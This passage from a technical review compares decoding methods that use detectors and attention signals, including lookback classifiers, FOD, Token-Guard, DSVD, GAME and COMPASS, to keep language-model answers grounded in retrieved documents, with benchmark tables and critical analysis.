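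In their training, a fragment counts as supported by the source if some sensible completion of it would be supported. "The commissioner, who took" therefore counts as supported until the text adds a detail that the source does not contain. In a summary with an unsupported span, every fragment that ends before the span is a positive example, and every fragment that includes the whole span is a negative one.

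A checker that reads text can also score individual candidates for the next token, which the lookback classifier cannot do. Harary and colleagues add each likely token to the text and compute p, the probability that the source supports the result. If p is below 0.5, they lower the token's raw score by adding λ · log(p ÷ (1 − p)), a negative number whose strength is set by λ. Other tokens keep their scores. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the share of supported sentences in XSum summaries rose from 81.5 to 87.0 percent, as measured by a separate, larger entailment model. With a one-billion-parameter generator, it rose from 66.7 to 74.8 percent, compared with 70.9 percent for Wan and colleagues' earlier method, which completes a draft of the summary before scoring each token. The ordinary checker did worse than the fragment-trained one throughout.

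These are percentages of sentences, not of whole summaries, so they are not comparable with those of Chuang and colleagues. They show that choosing among continuations with a detector still helps newer and more accurate models. They are not evidence about internal signals, because the checker reads only text.

### Chunk length

A longer chunk gives the detector more text to judge but gives the decoder fewer chances to choose. A 64-token answer has sixteen choices with four-token chunks and only four with sixteen-token chunks. Chuang and colleagues tried three lengths, with eight candidates at each:

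| Detector | XSum: 4 tokens | XSum: 8 | XSum: 16 | Natural Questions: 4 tokens | Natural Questions: 8 | Natural Questions: 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback classifier | 53.2 | 58.6 | 57.7 | 75.4 | 74.2 | 74.3 |
| Large entailment model | 57.3 | 59.0 | 62.1 | 73.7 | 74.2 | 74.4 |
| Hidden states, layer 24 | 47.6 | 47.5 | 51.2 | 75.0 | 73.9 | 72.5 |

They conclude that chunk length needs little tuning because the gains are consistent across lengths. That holds for Natural Questions, but on XSum four-token chunks gave less than half the gain of eight-token ones. The delay in the attention signal may be one reason. The first set of ratios is the same for every candidate, so a quarter of the averaged signal in a four-token chunk doesn't help distinguish the candidates, compared with one sixteenth in a sixteen-token chunk.

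The entailment model improved steadily on XSum as chunks grew, as expected, since it judges statements. A hidden-state probe beat greedy decoding on XSum only with sixteen-token chunks, scoring 51.2 percent, though the 2.2-point difference could be chance. Eight tokens is a reasonable starting point for the lookback classifier, and an entailment model should probably get longer chunks.

### A larger model with a borrowed detector

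Training a detector requires labelled text and access to the model's attention, so reusing one on another model would be convenient. Chuang and colleagues tried using the 7B model's detector on Llama-2-13B-Chat, which has 1,600 attention heads to the 7B model's 1,024. Heads in one model don't correspond to particular heads in the other, so they ran both models over text the 7B model had written and fitted a linear regression to predict the 7B model's ratios from the 13B model's. During decoding, the regression converts each chunk's 1,600 average ratios into 1,024, which the original classifier then scores.

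In Chuang's experiments, greedy decoding with the 13B model scored 52.9 percent on XSum and 74.0 on Natural Questions. Classifiers trained on the 7B model's outputs raised XSum to 56.1 when the training task was news summarization, and Natural Questions to 76.4 when it was question answering. The method did not help when both the task and the model changed. A classifier trained on the 7B model's summaries scored 73.7 on Natural Questions with the 13B model, slightly below greedy decoding. Chuang again suggests distribution shift as the reason and leaves the problem to later work.

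A classifier trained on the 13B model's own ratios scored 57.9 on XSum, a gain of 5.0 points. That is about half the 9.6 points the same method gained with the 7B model, although the two models started only four points apart. Two models from the same family can't establish a trend, but the larger gain may not carry over to a larger or newer model. The borrowed classifier's gain of 3.2 points could be partly luck, since the test used only 1,000 summaries.

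### Attempts to repeat the result

*Gradient-guided Attention Map Editing* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a replication, using the method as a baseline for its own. It reports 58.3 percent on XSum and 74.2 percent on Natural Questions, almost exactly the original results.

It is unclear how independent these figures are. Wang and colleagues describe drawing their own random samples, including 1,000 questions in place of the original 2,655, yet their greedy baselines of 49.0 and 71.2 percent are identical to those in the original paper. They may have carried some baselines over from that paper, but their results on CNN and Daily Mail summaries are very different. In GPT-4o's evaluation, 21.4 percent of their greedy summaries were free of ungrounded content, compared with 49.6 percent in the original paper. *COMPASS*, another 2025 system, quotes the 9.6-point gain as a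 published result. So the evidence for lookback-guided chunk selection still comes mainly from one team and two Llama 2 models.

### Later systems that rank continuations

Several later systems keep the idea of ranking candidates with signals from inside the model but change the score.

*Token-Guard* (Zhu, Rong and Luo, 2026) scores tokens and segments without a trained classifier. The decoder first checks each candidate token using a weighted sum of its probability and the similarity between its hidden state and the average hidden state of the tokens already accepted. Runs of tokens that pass this check form segments. A segment's score weights its token scores by 0.5, the smoothness of its hidden-state changes from token to token by 0.3, and the similarity of its hidden states to the prompt's by 0.2. The decoder keeps segments that score above 0.75, discards those below 0.55 and repairs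 the rest.

On RAGTruth, the system raised F1 from 14.71 to 43.94 with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 36.12 to 45.89 with Qwen3-8B. F1 here measures word overlap with a reference answer, not grounding. Much of the improvement with Llama did not come from choosing segments, since F1 was still 39.20 without the segment scores. Removing the system's special prompt instead lowered F1 to 32.50. Only a fifth of the segment score compares the text with the prompt directly, so a fluent, probable continuation that the documents do not support could still score well. Zhu and colleagues did not compare their system with the lookback classifier, so it is unknown which one chooses better.

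All candidates for the next token share one attention pattern, so the pattern can't distinguish them. *Look Before You Leap* (Ryu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) offers a way around this problem with DESCAPE, a decoder tested without retrieved documents. Its probe takes the model's current hidden state and the embedding of a candidate token, the list of numbers that represents that token. The embedding differs between candidates, so the probe can rank them before the model has processed any of them.

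The probe estimates how much a candidate's log-probability depends on a group of middle layers that seem to recall facts. Fact-bearing words depend on these layers more than function words do, but unusually strong dependence is more common when the model is making something up. The decoder therefore starts with the token's log-probability, adds a bonus for moderate dependence, and subtracts a penalty for extreme dependence. It then uses beam search to keep the best partial texts.

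Ryu and colleagues report better factual accuracy only in some settings. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the score on FActScore, which checks the individual claims in generated biographies, rose from 47.1 to 67.2. On Natural Questions, the share of answers that exactly matched a reference fell from 10.1 to 1.8 percent. Ordinary beam search scored 7.7, so the beam alone does not account for the fall. Word overlap with the reference fell only from 25.2 to 23.4, which suggests that many answers still had some of the right words but in a different or longer form. On biographies, Mistral-7B gained only 0.9 points and Qwen2.5-7B only 0.1, so a system that relies on the gain seen with Llama could easily do worse than expected with another model.

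*HaloProbe* (2026) applies nearly the same loop as the lookback method to image captions. The model samples several continuations, a detector estimates whether each object they mention is really in the picture, and the decoder keeps the best continuation. Its score counts correct mentions as well as wrong ones, with a setting that balances fewer errors against covering more of the picture. The lookback score has no term for correct mentions, so a chunk that makes no claim can score higher than one that makes a correct and useful claim.

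### When no candidate is grounded

Even a perfect detector can only choose from what the model samples. Chuang and colleagues name this as the upper limit of their method. If each candidate is grounded with probability p, and the k candidates are independent samples from the same text, then

P(no grounded candidate) = (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.2 and eight candidates, this is 0.8⁸ = 0.168, so the whole pool fails about 17 percent of the time. With p = 0.05 it fails 66 percent of the time, and with p = 0.5 only 0.4 percent. If an answer has five places where p is 0.2, even a perfect detector succeeds at all five only about 40 percent of the time.

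An average p understates the limit. Suppose p is 0.4 in half of the difficult places and zero in the other half, perhaps because the model misreads the passage the same way every time. The average is still 0.2, but the pool now fails in 51 percent of places instead of 17 percent, and extra candidates would help only in the first half. This matters for retrieved documents because the model can have a firm memory that conflicts with the passage, and every sample then repeats the same error.

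The detectors described so far are also far from perfect. Suppose exactly one of eight candidates is grounded, and the detector has an AUROC of 0.66 for candidates at the same point in the answer. If its scores for grounded and ungrounded chunks follow normal distributions with equal variance, it picks the grounded one about 26 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for a random choice. It picks a grounded chunk much more often when most of the candidates are grounded.

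Earlier choices also affect p. A chunk such as "The commissioner, who took office in" may be grounded, but if the article never gives the date, hardly any continuation will be grounded. The first chunk's score doesn't reflect this, and the decoder has already discarded the alternatives to that chunk. It then appends the highest-scoring of eight ungrounded dates, because the loop has no rule for rejecting all the candidates.

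## Stopping, going back and searching sentence by sentence

Faithfulness-oriented decoding (FOD), which Wu and colleagues published in 2024 along with SynCheck, can reject every candidate sentence, unlike a decoder that always appends the best one. FOD deletes a sentence if its SynCheck score is too low, and ends the answer when no acceptable sentence follows. Internal signals guide FOD only in part, because SynCheck combines them with an entailment checker.

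### The algorithm

FOD first writes greedily, then searches:

1. Write the next sentence greedily and score it. If it scores at least 0.7, keep it and repeat.
2. At the first sentence below 0.7, delete that sentence and start the search. The text before it becomes the first draft.
3. Sample three possible next sentences for each draft, and drop any that score below 0.85.
4. Rank the extended drafts by the average score of all their sentences, and keep the best two.
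5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until a draft reaches its end or no sampled sentence survives. Return the draft with the highest average.

If no greedy sentence scores below 0.7, the result is the greedy answer. Once the search starts, greedy decoding does not resume.

The search samples three sentences in its first round, when it has one draft, and six in any round when it has two. An answer is therefore most likely to end right after the deletion. If each sampled sentence had a 30 percent chance of reaching 0.85, all three would fail 34 percent of the time, and all six would fail 12 percent of the time.

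The search also stops as soon as either draft is finished and returns the one with the higher average, even if that draft is unfinished. Wu and colleagues found that keeping more drafts generally made answers less informative, perhaps because one of a more varied set finishes sooner.

A sentence that scores 0.8 passes in the greedy stage but fails in the search. Wu and colleagues chose both thresholds because they worked well in general and used them for every task and model. A stricter threshold for the search makes sense because each extra sample is another chance to draw an ungrounded sentence that the detector scores too high.

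### One biography, step by step

Wu and colleagues print a biography of Blanca Errázuriz, a Chilean socialite, that Llama 2 7B Chat wrote from retrieved passages. Its four sentences have these SynCheck scores:

- 0.954 for a sentence that introduces her as the former wife of the football player John de Saulles
- 0.033 for one that gives her birthplace and birth year, and says that he was 15 years older
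- 0.912 for one about how she shot him in 1917 and a court acquitted her
- 0.654 for one about her friendship with Rudolph Valentino

FOD would keep the first sentence and delete the second. It would never write the third in its original form, even though the passages support it. The table uses invented sentences and scores to show how the search might continue.

| Round | Draft | Sampled sentence | Score | Result |
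|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First sentence only | "She was also known as Bianca de Saulles." | 0.95 | Kept as draft A, average 0.952 |
| 1 | First sentence only | "She was born in Chile on 9 April 1894." | 0.90 | Kept as draft B, average 0.927 |
| 1 | First sentence only | "She was a friend of Rudolph Valentino." | 0.62 | Dropped |
| 2 | A | "She was born in Chile in 1894." | 0.87 | Kept, average 0.925 |
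| 2 | B | "In August 1917 she shot and killed de Saulles." | 0.94 | Kept, average 0.931 |
| 2 | A and B | Four others | Below 0.85 | Dropped |
| 3 | A and B | Six sentences | Below 0.85 | All dropped, so the answer ends |

Draft B was behind after the first round but ahead after the second, which is why the decoder keeps two drafts. The decoder returns B, a three-sentence biography that ends with the killing. The passages support every sentence, but the biography omits the acquittal. If all three samples had failed in round 1, the answer would have been the opening sentence alone, or empty if that sentence had failed too.

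### Results on six tasks

Wu and colleagues tested FOD on the same six tasks as SynCheck, using two 2023 models, Llama 2 7B Chat and Mistral 7B Instruct. One of the three sets of biographies, called "Famous" below, covers 100 well-known people. "Swapped" covers the same people, but each person's passages were written about someone else and had the names replaced. A biography grounded in those passages repeats false facts, so a gain on "Swapped" means that the output follows the context more closely, not that it is more accurate.

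A model split each answer into short statements, and an automatic checker compared them with the context. Each cell below gives the share of statements that were grounded, then the number of statements per answer. Abstention withholds an answer if any sentence scores below 0.7. Reranking samples six whole answers and returns the one with the highest average SynCheck score. "Stop only" is FOD without the search, so it returns the greedy text up to the first low-scoring sentence.

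**Llama 2 7B Chat**

| Task | Greedy | Context-aware decoding | Abstention | Reranking | Stop only | Full FOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 0.628 / 10.9 | 0.710 / 10.4 | 0.639 / 3.5 | 0.745 / 9.3 | 0.737 / 4.0 | 0.768 / 4.3 |
| Summaries | 0.716 / 9.4 | 0.755 / 9.5 | 0.712 / 9.0 | 0.757 / 9.8 | 0.744 / 8.4 | 0.770 / 9.5 |
| Businesses | 0.440 / 13.3 | 0.468 / 14.0 | 0.422 / 8.2 | 0.474 / 13.4 | 0.556 / 7.3 | 0.529 / 10.4 |
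| Biographies | 0.489 / 8.0 | 0.278 / 7.4 | 0.509 / 2.8 | 0.466 / 10.4 | 0.532 / 4.5 | 0.507 / 5.1 |
| Famous | 0.766 / 9.5 | 0.611 / 22.4 | 0.809 / 2.3 | 0.621 / 10.0 | 0.843 / 4.5 | 0.870 / 4.8 |
| Swapped | 0.603 / 7.6 | 0.476 / 19.2 | 0.584 / 1.1 | 0.563 / 12.9 | 0.668 / 3.0 | 0.735 / 3.5 |
| Average | 0.607 / 9.8 | 0.549 / 13.8 | 0.613 / 4.5 | 0.604 / 11.0 | 0.680 / 5.3 | 0.697 / 6.3 |

**Mistral 7B Instruct**

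| Task | Greedy | Context-aware decoding | Abstention | Reranking | Stop only | Full FOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 0.725 / 7.4 | 0.759 / 7.1 | 0.701 / 0.9 | 0.737 / 6.2 | 0.781 / 1.3 | 0.846 / 4.0 |
| Summaries | 0.737 / 10.2 | 0.799 / 11.6 | 0.757 / 7.7 | 0.802 / 11.2 | 0.790 / 6.3 | 0.796 / 10.9 |
| Businesses | 0.431 / 14.4 | 0.378 / 17.9 | 0.441 / 11.9 | 0.457 / 14.9 | 0.603 / 4.7 | 0.440 / 13.6 |
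| Biographies | 0.482 / 11.2 | 0.389 / 11.9 | 0.456 / 2.8 | 0.395 / 12.5 | 0.510 / 8.2 | 0.439 / 8.5 |
| Famous | 0.741 / 7.9 | 0.698 / 13.7 | 0.737 / 3.1 | 0.652 / 7.5 | 0.756 / 6.2 | 0.769 / 6.6 |
| Swapped | 0.598 / 7.2 | 0.539 / 13.9 | 0.706 / 2.3 | 0.552 / 11.3 | 0.692 / 4.5 | 0.716 / 4.9 |
| Average | 0.619 / 9.7 | 0.594 / 12.7 | 0.633 / 4.8 | 0.599 / 10.6 | 0.688 / 5.2 | 0.668 / 8.1 |

Wu and colleagues print 3.7 as abstention's average number of statements for Llama, but their six task figures average 4.5.

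FOD raised the average grounded share by 9.0 points for Llama and 4.9 for Mistral. The 12 percent improvement over greedy decoding that Wu and colleagues report is relative, not a difference in points. FOD beat greedy decoding in 11 of the 12 comparisons, losing only on Mistral's ordinary biographies, where the share fell from 0.482 to 0.439. Context-aware decoding helped with questions and summaries but did badly on all three biography sets. It more than doubled the length of Llama's biographies of famous people and lowered the share of their statements that were grounded.

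### Counting the statements lost

A higher grounded share can come from removing ungrounded statements, adding grounded ones or making fewer statements overall. Multiplying the share by the number of statements per answer gives the approximate number that are grounded, and the rest are ungrounded. The table compares greedy decoding with full FOD.

| Task | Llama: grounded | Llama: ungrounded | Mistral: grounded | Mistral: ungrounded |
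|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 6.8 → 3.3 | 4.1 → 1.0 | 5.4 → 3.4 | 2.0 → 0.6 |
| Summaries | 6.7 → 7.3 | 2.7 → 2.2 | 7.5 → 8.7 | 2.7 → 2.2 |
| Businesses | 5.9 → 5.5 | 7.4 → 4.9 | 6.2 → 6.0 | 8.2 → 7.6 |
| Biographies | 3.9 → 2.6 | 4.1 → 2.5 | 5.4 → 3.7 | 5.8 → 4.8 |
| Famous | 7.3 → 4.2 | 2.2 → 0.6 | 5.9 → 5.1 | 2.0 → 1.5 |
| Swapped | 4.6 → 2.6 | 3.0 → 0.9 | 4.3 → 3.5 | 2.9 → 1.4 |
| Average | 5.9 → 4.2 | 3.9 → 2.0 | 5.8 → 5.1 | 3.9 → 3.0 |

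These products are approximate because the grounded share leaves out empty answers, while the statement count includes them as zeros.

On questions, FOD removed about three-quarters of Llama's ungrounded statements but also about half of its grounded ones. On summaries, grounded statements rose slightly for both models while ungrounded ones fell. Averaged over all tasks, Llama lost 1.6 grounded statements and 1.9 ungrounded ones per answer. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse a false claim is than a missing one.

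The automatic checker probably rejects many supported statements, so the real trade-off would be worse. Human annotators judged 90.7 percent of the sentences in Llama's answers to the test questions grounded, and 80.5 percent of those in its business descriptions. The checker accepted only 62.8 percent of the statements in the greedy answers to the questions and 44.0 percent of those in the greedy business descriptions. The annotators read a different set of Llama's answers, but a sentence counts as ungrounded if any part of it is, so we would expect a lower share of sentences than of statements to be grounded.

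### Withholding, stopping or searching on

When a sentence scores low, a system can withhold the whole answer, keep only the text before that sentence, or search for a better continuation. The same multiplication gives the average number of statements the reader gets under each option.

| Response to a low score | Llama: grounded | Llama: ungrounded | Mistral: grounded | Mistral: ungrounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
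| None (greedy) | 5.9 | 3.9 | 5.8 | 3.9 |
| Withhold the answer | 2.7 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Keep the text before it | 3.6 | 1.7 | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| Search on | 4.2 | 2.0 | 5.1 | 3.0 |

Stopping early and keeping the earlier text leaves more grounded statements and slightly fewer ungrounded ones than abstaining, which withholds the whole answer. But abstaining kept more statements on summaries and business descriptions for both models, which is somewhat puzzling. Both rules leave an answer unchanged if it has no low-scoring sentence, so with the same greedy answers and scores, stopping early could never keep less text than abstaining. The two runs probably differed in some other way, so the comparison is only rough.

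Most of FOD's improvement comes from stopping. For Llama, stopping alone accounted for 7.3 of the 9.0 points gained in the grounded share, and the search then added about 0.7 grounded and 0.3 ungrounded statements per answer. For Mistral, the search added about 1.6 grounded and 1.3 ungrounded statements per answer, and the grounded share fell by 2 points.

The search did worst on Mistral's business descriptions, where it added about three grounded statements and nearly six ungrounded ones per description, although SynCheck had scored every added sentence at 0.85 or higher. SynCheck had ranked sentences well on ordinary text from this task. The checker that labeled the statements may be too strict, or the search may have found sentences that SynCheck overrates.

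How well stopping works depends heavily on how often the detector raises a false alarm. If it wrongly flags one grounded sentence in ten, and the errors are independent, an eight-sentence answer with no mistakes has only a 43 percent chance of being delivered in full. An answer cut short can also look complete, as the Errázuriz biography does, whereas a user who gets a refusal knows that something is missing.

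Withholding an answer makes more sense when the system has a fallback, such as a new search or a human reply. *Generate but Verify*, by Filice, Haramaty and colleagues, treats predicting whether an answer is faithful as part of the answering task, because many applications use that prediction to trigger a fallback. The experiments with FOD don't count the benefit of a fallback when scoring abstention.

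Some of the loss comes from deleting whole sentences. The Errázuriz sentence that scored 0.033 included her correct birthplace and birth year. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) repairs answers one factual claim at a time so that the supported part of a sentence can stay. It compares plain removal with two kinds of rewriting and measures how much content each retains. The repair starts from a complete answer, so it could follow FOD but not replace it.

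### Comparing answers of equal length

Support for a model's statements can weaken as an answer gets longer, so a decoder could raise its grounded share just by stopping sooner. To check for this, Wu and colleagues cut every Llama answer to its first L sentences, with L from 1 to 10, and measured the grounded share of what was left (Faithfulness@L). FOD scored higher than greedy search and context-aware decoding on all six tasks.

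This is good evidence that FOD does more than avoid the weaker ends of long answers. But cutting sets only a maximum length, so an answer that FOD ended after two sentences still has two at L = 10, while the greedy answer may have ten. The comparison is fairest at small L, where most answers have the full number of sentences. Even there, the averages may cover different questions, because FOD can return nothing for the hardest ones and empty answers don't count towards the share. Comparing only the questions that both methods answered would fix this.

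### Why reranking whole answers did not help on average

Reranking uses the same detector as FOD, yet its average grounded share was slightly below greedy decoding's for both models. With both models, reranking beat greedy decoding on questions, summaries and business descriptions but lost on all three biography sets.

Reranking full answers cannot combine the good parts of different answers. Suppose an answer has eight sentences, each grounded with probability 0.8, independently of the others. Only 17 percent of answers are entirely grounded, and six samples include at least one such answer 67 percent of the time. If a decoder instead samples six candidates for each sentence, all eight sentences have at least one grounded candidate more than 99 percent of the time. Real errors are not independent, however. *Monitoring Decoding* (Chang, Cao and Lin, 2025) points out that sampling full answers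 becomes ineffective when a model is confidently wrong every time. Sampling individual sentences also fails if every candidate repeats the error.

This explains why reranking does worse than FOD, but not why it does worse than greedy decoding. That is probably because sampled biographies are less grounded to begin with. Wu and colleagues also reranked Llama's answers by likelihood alone and by the entailment checker alone. On what appears to be the "Swapped" set (the column has the other set's label, but its figures match this one), the grounded share was 0.513 with likelihood, 0.538 with the entailment checker and 0.563 with SynCheck. Better scoring methods led to more grounded answers, but none reached the 0.603 of greedy decoding. Choosing a sample at random would have shown whether sampled biographies are less grounded, but the experiments did not include this test.

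Averaging the sentence scores probably adds to the problem. An answer whose three sentences score 0.95, 0.95 and 0.10 averages 0.67. Adding three more sentences at 0.95 raises the average to 0.81, although the bad sentence remains. The reranked biographies were longer than the greedy ones in five of six comparisons. FOD also ranks drafts by their average, but its thresholds remove individual bad sentences first.

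### Going back by a few tokens

FOD decides at the end of each sentence, whereas *DSVD* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scores every token and goes back a fixed distance. Small probes, one for each layer, read the hidden states, and their combined output estimates the probability that the model has just made an error. If this probability exceeds 0.5 for any of the last ten tokens, the decoder deletes all ten and generates five alternative continuations of 20 tokens each. It keeps the one with the best combination of likelihood and probe scores.

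The decoder goes back because the probes tend to flag an error slightly after it occurs. In a related test on science questions, a probe given only the question had an AUROC of 0.65, and one also given the model's answer had an AUROC of 0.87.

Guo and colleagues tested facts from memory, without retrieved documents, so their results don't measure grounding. The share of correct facts in biographies rose from 35.9 to 37.7 percent with Llama 3 8B and from 25.6 to 28.1 percent with Qwen2.5 7B. Llama 2 7B gained most on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, where its combined score for truth and informativeness rose from 31.9 to 48.4. Using token probabilities instead of the probes to decide when to go back lowered that score to 29.2, worse than never going back. Ignoring the probes when choosing among the five continuations lowered it by only 0.8 points. The method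 for deciding when to go back therefore seems to matter more in this system than the method for choosing a replacement.

Going back doesn't help if the model then writes the same text again, as it would with greedy decoding. FOD avoids this by sampling, and *DSVD* by beam search. *Do Uncertainty Signals Help?* (2026), a study of code generation, also lowers the weight of continuations that have already failed. After two failures at the same place, its method uses the model's uncertainty to decide how far back to go. Code is an easier case because syntax checks and test programs can show that a line is wrong.

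Ryu and colleagues object to this whole approach, arguing that a model that checks itself has trouble correcting errors it is confident in. *Monitoring Decoding* avoids that problem by using a large external model to check every few new tokens, and it replaces suspicious ones through a tree search. However, the method is slower than using internal signals.

Newer model designs also make going back harder. An ordinary transformer stores separate entries for each past token, so the decoder can undo text by deleting the latest entries. Some layers in Qwen3.5 combine all past tokens into one running state, and the decoder cannot remove the latest tokens from it. *CLOSE* (2026), a system for image captions, therefore saves copies of that state for the last 16 steps. In 16 trials with the 9-billion-parameter model, restoring a copy reproduced the next 30 tokens exactly. Reprocessing the earlier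 text in one pass introduced small rounding differences, which changed the text in three trials. Many sentences take more than 16 steps, so FOD would need to save a copy at each sentence boundary.

### Token-Guard's three levels of checking

Token-Guard, which Zhu and colleagues published in January 2026, can repair text, reassemble it or refuse to answer. Its token and segment scores are internal, since they use only token probabilities and hidden states. The final stage is less clearly internal, because it weights each segment by a "knowledge-verification score" that compares the text with relevant knowledge sources. Zhu and colleagues do not specify how they compute this score.

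When a segment's score is middling, the system finds its lowest-scoring token and rewrites that token and its two neighbours, up to three times. Later segments stay as they are, which saves work but leaves any text that depended on the old wording. The system then groups similar segments, takes a representative one from each group and joins them into an answer, not necessarily in their original order. It scores the result for factual support, F, and for logical flow, L:

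global score = F × L ÷ (F + L − F × L)

The answer's global score must reach 0.7. If F and L are both 0.8, the global score is only 0.67, so both have to be about 0.83. An answer that falls short goes back for another attempt. The system replies "cannot answer" if F and L are both below 0.5, or if two rounds fail to produce an acceptable answer.

Zhu and colleagues do not report how often the system refuses, and we cannot tell from their word-overlap scores whether Token-Guard loses fewer grounded statements than FOD. Removing the final stage lowered the overlap score on RAGTruth from 43.94 to 41.05, so most of the gain comes from earlier steps. Token-Guard did worse with a smaller, 3-billion-parameter Llama model, scoring 15.66 on RAGTruth, while simply prompting that model to reason step by step scored 32.70. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the long contexts, which smaller models handle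 poorly.

Token-Guard's published failures include an ungrounded answer that passed every check. The question was which religion is least common in Greater Manchester, and the passage listed 0.2 percent of residents as Buddhist and 0.1 percent as Sikh. Token-Guard answered "Buddhist". The word appears in the passage and fits the topic, so similarity between hidden states gives little reason to reject it.

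## Rewriting a flagged passage by changing the model's attention

Deleting a flagged passage and sampling again fails if the model nearly always makes the same mistake. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Attention-Guided Context Decoding for Mitigating Context Faithfulness Hallucinations*, examined wrong answers to questions whose documents contained the right answer. The correct first token ranked second to fourth in 43 percent of cases and in the top ten in 66 percent. Resampling could often have found it, but in the other third of cases it ranked so low that extra samples would seldom help.

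A detector can instead trigger a change in the model's computation, so that the model samples its next attempt from different probabilities. If the change raised the chance of a grounded candidate from 5 to 30 percent, one attempt with the change would be almost as likely to produce a grounded candidate as eight attempts without it.

Most such systems change the model's attention. An attention head computes its weights by applying softmax to a raw score for each earlier token. Adding a bias b to a token's raw score multiplies its weight by eᵇ before softmax rescales the weights to sum to 1. With a bias of 1 on every token of the passage, a head that had put half its attention on the passage would put 73 percent there.

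### Pushing each head in its own direction

Wang and colleagues built Guided Attention Map Editing (GAME) around a lookback classifier. It works in eight-token chunks:

1. Write the next chunk greedily and average each head's lookback ratio over it.
2. Score the chunk with the classifier. If the score reaches a threshold λ, keep the chunk and go on to the next.
3. Otherwise, work out for each head whether a higher ratio would raise or lower the score. This gives the head a direction Δ of +1, −1 or 0.
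4. Write the chunk again with the attention changed to softmax(s + η · Δ · b), where s is the raw scores, b the bias and η its strength.
5. Score the new chunk. If no attempt passes within the allowed number, keep the one with the highest score.

The direction in step 3 is the sign of the classifier's gradient. For a logistic classifier with score c, the gradient for head i is

∂c/∂rᵢ = c(1 − c) · wᵢ

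Since c(1 − c) is always positive, the gradient has the same sign as the head's weight. In the earlier two-head example, with weights of 4 and −2, GAME would push head A towards the context and head B away from it in every flagged chunk. The chunk affects only which heads the system leaves alone, because Δ is zero when the gradient is smaller than 0.0001. GAME therefore applies nearly the same correction whenever the detector flags a chunk. Under greedy decoding, further attempts will also tend to repeat the first rewrite unless the strength changes.

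The bias for the token at position i is 1/i, which is meant to offset the tendency of attention to fade with distance. But it shrinks so quickly that most of a long article would hardly be affected. At a strength of 2, the formula multiplies the weight on the first token by 7.4, on the tenth by 1.22 and on the hundredth by 1.02. The first few tokens of a prompt, which get the largest boost, may be instructions rather than article text. Wang and colleagues also tried a bias of 1 on every context token, which gave 54.3 percent of XSum summaries free of ungrounded content, compared with 59.0 percent for the decaying bias. The shape of the bias therefore matters, but the formula makes it doubtful that the gain comes from more attention to the whole article.

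### How strong an edit the model can take

Before adding the detector, Wang and colleagues applied the same bias to every head of Llama-2-7B and had it summarise XSum articles. They scored the summaries with ROUGE-1, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. The score rose from 0.240 without a bias to 0.242 at a strength of 1, then fell to 0.228 at 2 and 0.083 at 5. On Natural Questions, strengths above 2 produced nonsense, so they kept the strength, η, between 0 and 2.

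Biasing attention too strongly can make the text less fluent. The best setting improved ROUGE-1 by less than 0.003, while a setting five times as strong destroyed most of the summary. Attention heads do more than look up facts, and a large bias overrides their other functions. GAME limits the damage by editing only flagged chunks, but Wang and colleagues do not report ROUGE for the full system. GPT-4o judged only whether GAME's summaries contained unsupported information, so a clumsy or vague summary could still pass.

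### What GAME improved

The table gives the percentage of summaries free of ungrounded content for the first two datasets, and the percentage of responses containing an accepted answer for the last two. TriviaQA is a set of trivia questions, each paired here with a web document.

| Model | Decoding | XSum | CNN and Daily Mail | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Greedy | 49.0 | 21.4 | 71.2 | 83.8 |
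| Llama-2-7B | GAME | 59.0 | 23.2 | 73.2 | 86.8 |
| Phi-3-mini | Greedy | 50.4 | 20.3 | 69.0 | 80.3 |
| Phi-3-mini | GAME | 52.3 | 22.5 | 72.0 | 82.3 |

On XSum, Llama's summaries with ungrounded content fell from 510 to 410 out of 1,000. The other gains were 1.8 to 3.0 points. With 1,000 examples each, most of these could individually be due to chance, although all eight results improved.

In Wang and colleagues' own comparison, choosing among sampled chunks did about as well as GAME, scoring 0.7 points lower on XSum and 1.0 point higher on Natural Questions. So GAME's clear advantage is speed.

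The results for Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, are harder to interpret. All the experiments used one classifier, trained on Llama's attention. Both models have 1,024 heads, so the classifier can take Phi-3's ratios as input, but the two models' heads do not correspond. The scores and directions for Phi-3 are therefore close to arbitrary. Its gains of about 2 points may be chance, or almost any change to the attention might have produced them.

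For Llama, the directions seem to matter. When every head got the same push, the scores were 53.9 percent on XSum and 71.7 percent on Natural Questions, so about half of the XSum gain came without separate directions. A test with random directions would have shown whether the classifier's choice of heads accounts for the rest.

The threshold λ also has a narrow useful range. On Natural Questions, values below 0.7 gave the same results as greedy decoding. Raising λ improved results at first, then made them worse because the system began to rewrite chunks that had been fine.

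### A correction that rises and falls with the risk

GAME's edit is either on or off. *COMPASS* adjusts it continuously and never goes back, so it changes the text to come and leaves earlier errors in place. It borrows the PID controller from engineering, a feedback rule of the kind that holds an oven at a set temperature. The loop runs at every token by default:

1. **Measure.** For each head, take the share p of its attention that falls on the passage, and convert it to log(p ÷ (1 − p)).
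2. **Estimate the risk.** A set of decision trees reads the level, spread and trend of these values over the last 4, 8 and 16 tokens. For Llama-2-7B that makes 9,216 inputs. The output is the probability that the text is ungrounded, which the system smooths by taking 80 percent of the previous estimate and 20 percent of the new one.
3. **Compare with the target.** The excess is the smoothed risk minus a set threshold. An excess within 0.01 of zero counts as zero.
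4. **Set the strength.** Add 0.8 times the current excess to 0.2 times the running total of past excesses, and keep the result between 0 and 1.
5. **Apply it.** Choose 16 heads in each layer of the upper half of the model, divide the strength among them, and add each head's portion to its raw scores for the passage when the model computes the next token.

The running total makes the system respond more strongly when risk persists. If the excess stays at 0.2, the rule gives a strength of 0.20 at the first token and 0.56 at the tenth. When the risk drops below the threshold, the total shrinks and the bias fades. The "D" in PID refers to a third term, which depends on how fast the risk is changing, but its published setting is zero.

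The strength can also grow by a factor of only about 1.22 per token, so it would need about 35 tokens to rise from a value such as 0.001 to its maximum. The median ungrounded span that Itkin measured in RAGTruth was five tokens long, so many errors would end before the correction had a noticeable effect.

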